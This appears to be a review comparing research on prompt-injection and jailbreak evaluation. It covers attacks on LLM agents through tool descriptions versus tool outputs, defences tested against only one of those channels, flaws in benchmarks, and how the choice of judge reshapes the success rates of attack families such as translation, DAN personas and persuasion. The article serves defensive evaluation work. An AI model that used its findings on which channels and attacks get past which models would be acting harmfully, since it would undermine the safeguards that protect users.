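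Small changes to the template had large effects. On a selection of models that were vulnerable through descriptions, removing one component raised the template's success rate from 42.2% to between 46.7% and 58.3%. The instruction alone still worked 21.7% of the time. Sakib and colleagues did not test these versions in outputs, so they can't say whether a different template would have produced the same reversals. They also found that a model's vulnerability varied more with the attacker's goal than with the entry point.

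### Whether a model has a stable weak entry point

Sakib and colleagues tested whether the differences between entry points carry over from some tasks to others. They set aside one group of tasks at a time and used the other three groups to predict which entry point would be worse for each model. They were right in 40 of 52 cases (76.9%).

That is less impressive than it sounds, because outputs were the worse entry point in most cases. Always choosing outputs would have been right 34 times, counting ties as Sakib and colleagues apparently did. The prediction did better than that only because of Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4, which were weaker through descriptions in every group of tasks. For the other 11 models, the prediction was right in 32 of 44 cases, while always choosing outputs was right in 34. The prediction was wrong all four times for Qwen3 32B.

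Testing each model through the entry point predicted to be weaker raised the average success rate from 37.5% to 44.0%, compared with 46.5% for a tester who already knew the weaker entry point. The gain of 6.6 points (before rounding) has a confidence interval from −1.5 to 18.2, so it may be zero for models in general. Predicting from other companies' models did worse than always choosing outputs as the entry point. Trying both entry points on five pairs of user task and attacker's goal reached 44.1%, about the same as the main method, and needs no earlier results for the model.

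A small test outside AgentDojo gave mixed results. Sakib and colleagues ran four models through four simple scenarios, five times each. Gemini 3 Flash failed in every attack through descriptions and in none through outputs. GPT-4.1 was again weaker against attacks through outputs, failing in 100% of them and in 50% of those through descriptions. Llama 3.3 70B had been much weaker against attacks through outputs on AgentDojo, but here it failed more often in those through descriptions (75% against 25%). The runs used a setting that makes repeated answers nearly identical, so each rate is based on little more than four independent results.

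*Same Payload, Different Channel* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) is a larger comparison, testing 98 attacks on ten open-weight models. Each attack had two versions with identical harmful text, one in the user's message and one in a tool's description or output. At first, the agent had tools only in the second version, and five of the ten models failed more often when the attack came through a tool. When the agent had the same tools in both versions, and the same program checked for success, only two did. Much of the difference between these results comes from Qwen3 Next 80B. It obeyed 16.0% of the attacks in user messages when it had no tools and 83.7% when it had them, while it obeyed 41.5% of the attacks that came through tools.

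With tools available in both versions, 17 of the 45 pairs of models (38%) change order between user messages and tools, not far from the 45% that Sakib and colleagues found for a different pair of entry points.

Syed and Yasaei also conclude that models treat descriptions as instructions and outputs as data. Attacks in descriptions succeeded 53.3% of the time on models built for use as agents and 46.0% on general models. Attacks in outputs succeeded 6.7% of the time on the agent models and 16.7% on the general ones. Nine of the ten models were more vulnerable to attacks in descriptions. The 50 attacks in descriptions and the 24 in outputs are separate sets modelled on different benchmarks, though the paper presents them as the same text in two places. So the gap may exist because the output attacks were weaker.

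Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 20B, which appear in both studies, were more vulnerable to attacks through outputs in Sakib and colleagues' main experiment but through descriptions in Syed and Yasaei's. A report that names either entry point as Llama's weak spot therefore describes the model under only one set of tasks and texts. There is stronger evidence that Gemini 3 Flash has a real weakness through descriptions, since it was far more vulnerable there in all four groups of AgentDojo tasks and in the small test outside AgentDojo.

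Model rankings may carry over better when the entry point stays the same. Syed and Yasaei compared ten models' results on their own tool-description attacks with the same models' results on 379 attacks from MCPTox, a benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions. The rank correlation was 0.62, though with only ten models the confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.87. Success rates were far lower on MCPTox (1.8% to 20.8%) than on their own attacks (16% to 73%).

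An agent's vulnerability can also depend on what it is doing when the attack arrives. In *ASPI* (2026), attacks through tools almost never worked on the leading models while they were carrying out a task, whereas attacks in the user's message succeeded more than 60% to 80% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 resisted attacks through tools during a task but was more vulnerable when asking for clarification.

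### Defences tested through one entry point

Sakib and colleagues tested three of AgentDojo's defences on three models, using only the banking tasks. One defence repeats the user's request, another (spotlighting) puts markers around tool outputs, and the third is a filter that withholds tools from the agent.

| Defence | Success through outputs | Success through descriptions | User tasks completed when not attacked |
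|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeated request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Spotlighting | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Tool filter | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.1% |

When attacks are tested only through outputs, repeating the request reduces the number that succeed by more than two fifths. It doesn't help against attacks through descriptions, which succeed slightly more often than they do without it. The filter stops every attack through both entry points by leaving the agent with few tools, so the agent also completes fewer than half as many of the user's tasks.

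The three models are unusually exposed to attacks through descriptions. Across all 13 models, banking attacks succeeded 38.7% of the time through outputs and 36.4% through descriptions. The filter's effect on task completion may also be unusual. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested the same filter with GPT-4o on all four groups of tasks. With the filter, the share of completed tasks fell from 83.0% to 73.1%, and 6.8% of attacks through outputs succeeded.

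### Faults in the benchmark

Changing only the entry point isolates its effect within AgentDojo, but any fault in AgentDojo's tasks or checks affects both sides of the comparison. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found two faults in how AgentDojo measures whether an agent finishes the user's task while under attack.

In some tasks, the hostile text replaces information the agent needs. For example, it overwrites the items and amounts on a bill the user wants to pay, so even an agent that ignores the attack can't pay the bill correctly. Other tasks have checks that are too strict. In one, the agent has to send a summary to a colleague, but an agent that sends the right summary and one extra message fails because the check requires the colleague's inbox to contain exactly one more message than before.

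After Bhagwatkar and colleagues corrected such cases, the share of tasks that an undefended GPT-4o completed under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%. The benchmark itself had therefore caused about 11 points of the apparent damage. The fault also limits how well a defence can score, since removing a hostile instruction doesn't restore the missing bill. It shouldn't affect the completion rates reported for AutoDojo, which come from runs without attacks.

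These corrections concern the user's task, not whether the attack succeeded, so they don't undermine the reversals between entry points. Sakib and colleagues also added their text to the end of a tool's output instead of replacing the output. But they had to correct three of the banking checks, which had missed attacks that succeeded in a different way. *What Counts as the Same Task?* tests for related faults by checking whether the inserted text leaves the task valid and whether any task counts as complete when the agent does nothing.

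A fault in a benchmark's design can also create most of an attack's measured success. Agent Security Bench, another test of agents, adds the attacker's tools to the ones the agent has selected and counts any use of them as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let GPT-4o choose freely from all the tools, including the attacker's, the success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.25%. A developer who trusted the original figure would have tried to fix a weakness that came largely from the benchmark's design.

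Bhagwatkar and colleagues are promoting their own defence, a second model that rewrites tool outputs to remove hostile instructions. No attack got past it on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, though their own stronger attacks later succeeded 30% of the time on messaging tasks. Because the defence cleans only outputs, neither figure measures how well it would protect an agent from a hostile tool description.

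### Changing only the judge

AgentDojo uses a program to check what the agent did, so errors by a model acting as judge can't explain the reversals between entry points. Most jailbreak tests rely on a person or an automated judge to assess the response, so an apparent weak point may come from the judge's errors instead.

In Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, a group at Fujitsu ran 25 of garak's attack categories against three models and had two judges score the same responses, about 23,000 in all. One judge was garak's own set of detectors, which mostly look for particular words or patterns. The other was the language model Grok 4.1. For N responses, their rate of disagreement is

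D = (number of responses on which the judges differ) / N

D was above 5% in 22 of the 25 categories and above 50% in six. It was lowest, at 1.3%, for attacks that ask a model to continue a piece of text, and highest, at 97%, for attacks that try to make a model support misleading claims.

Two judges can disagree on far more responses than the difference in their success rates suggests, because opposite verdicts cancel out. If they disagree on half of the responses, and each counts half of those as successes, their success rates are equal. But a developer would get a different list of bypasses from each judge, and could repair different things depending on which judge was used.

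To find out which judge was more often right, Erez and colleagues had GPT-5.2 independently assess the responses in the 22 unstable categories. On average, Garak's detectors agreed with it 72% of the time and Grok agreed with it 89% of the time, but agreement varied widely between categories.

| Attack category | Garak's detectors agree with GPT-5.2 | Grok 4.1 agrees with GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims | 2.0% | 93.7% |
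| Malware generation | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Persona jailbreaks ("DAN") | 65.7% | 92.3% |
| Encoding | 71.7% | 73.7% |
| Tree search | 82.1% | 74.6% |
| Replay of leaked text | 88.0% | 79.0% |

A ranking of these categories by success rate would partly reflect how well garak's detectors judge each one. This is a further reason to doubt garak's late-2024 results for code generation, although those tests used an older version of garak. Their prompts mostly asked for malware, one of the categories its detectors judge worst.

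GPT-5.2 is an imperfect standard. One of the paper's authors labelled 200 responses by hand, only about eight per category, and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. Most of the disagreements were responses that GPT-5.2 wrongly counted as successes, especially in encoding. Grok may also agree with GPT-5.2 partly because both are language models that make similar mistakes.

Erez and colleagues report that success rates could be wrong by up to 33 percentage points in either direction, even with Grok as the judge. They use the share of responses on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagree as the margin of error, so a success rate would be wrong by that much only if all the errors were in the same direction.

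Accuracy peaked at 89.9% when Grok replaced 17 detectors. Replacing all of them was less accurate because simple rules did better in a few categories. Replacing only the worst few raised accuracy from 72% to 81.9% and added about 15 cents to the cost of a scan.

### When judge errors change the order

A poor judge doesn't necessarily put attack families in the wrong order. With TPR and FPR again standing for the shares of successful and failed attacks that the judge counts as successes, a family whose true success rate is α has an expected rate of

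FPR + (TPR − FPR)·α

If TPR and FPR are the same for every family, and TPR is larger than FPR, a family with a higher α always has a higher expected rate. The judge's errors then shrink the gaps between families but change their order only by chance. The order can reverse on average only if the error rates differ between families.

Suppose role-play attacks succeed 10% of the time and encoding attacks 5%, and the judge catches 90% of the successes in both. If it wrongly counts 2% of failed role-play attacks and 15% of failed encoding attacks as successes, perhaps because it mistakes garbled replies for compliance, the expected measured success rates are 10.8% for role-play and 18.8% for encoding. The developer would then start with encoding, even though role-play succeeds twice as often.

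Checking that the judge is equally accurate on both families doesn't rule this out. In the earlier example from Chouldechova and colleagues, the judge is 80% accurate on each of two systems that both fail half the time, yet the reported failure rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. If the judge's error rates differed in the same way between two attack families on one system, one family would appear 14 points more successful even though both succeed half the time.

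Real judges make more errors on some models than on others, and possibly on some attacks than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. They also suggest that attacks using strings of nonsense may confuse a model into giving irrelevant answers that judges then count as successes.

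Nguyen and colleagues show how far the choice of judge can change a ranking of attacks. They tested eight attacks on three small models with 50 requests each, and used three judges. One was a keyword rule that counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The others were a classifier trained on human preferences and the model Qwen3 30B, which followed StrongREJECT's scoring instructions. Translating requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time according to the keyword rule, 62.7% according to the classifier and 2.7% according to Qwen3. This attack ranked first of the eight with the keyword rule and the classifier, and last with Qwen3.

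The responses help explain this. Of 50 final responses from the model Vicuna, 31 only translated the request back into English, with no refusal and no harmful help. Switching from the keyword rule to Qwen3 reverses the order of 20 of the 28 pairs of attacks, so the two rankings are closer to opposite than to identical. The most successful attack on each model also changes.

| Model | Keyword rule | Trained classifier | Qwen3 30B |
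|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Translation (92%) | Repeated revision by another model (60%) | Fictional framing (30%) |
| Vicuna 7B | Translation and AutoDAN (both 100%) | Translation (80%) | Persuasion (100%) |
| Qwen3 8B | Repeated rephrasing (100%) | Translation (58%) | Fictional framing (50%) |

Qwen3 30B is probably the best of the three judges at recognising useless answers, but nobody has checked its accuracy on these responses. It also wrote the persuasion prompts. These ranked first when Qwen3 30B was the judge, with a 52.7% success rate, but succeeded only 6.7% of the time according to the classifier. Confirming that Vicuna is weakest against persuasion would require an independent judge.

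The order of the models was more stable. Averaged over the eight attacks, Vicuna failed most often, Qwen3 8B came next and Llama 2 failed least often, whichever judge Nguyen and colleagues used. Three models provide only limited evidence, and in another study, cited by Chouldechova and colleagues, the order changed with the judge. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%.

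Testers can correct for uneven errors if they label a sample of responses from each attack family by hand. This gives them an estimate of TPR and FPR for each family, and they can then rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate from the reported rate R:

α ≈ (R − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, this correction gives 50% for both systems. It becomes unreliable when the judge's true and false positive rates are close together, or when so few attacks succeed that the sample has too few successes to estimate the true positive rate. Pooling labels across attack families doesn't work because it hides the differences in judge error that can put the families in the wrong order.
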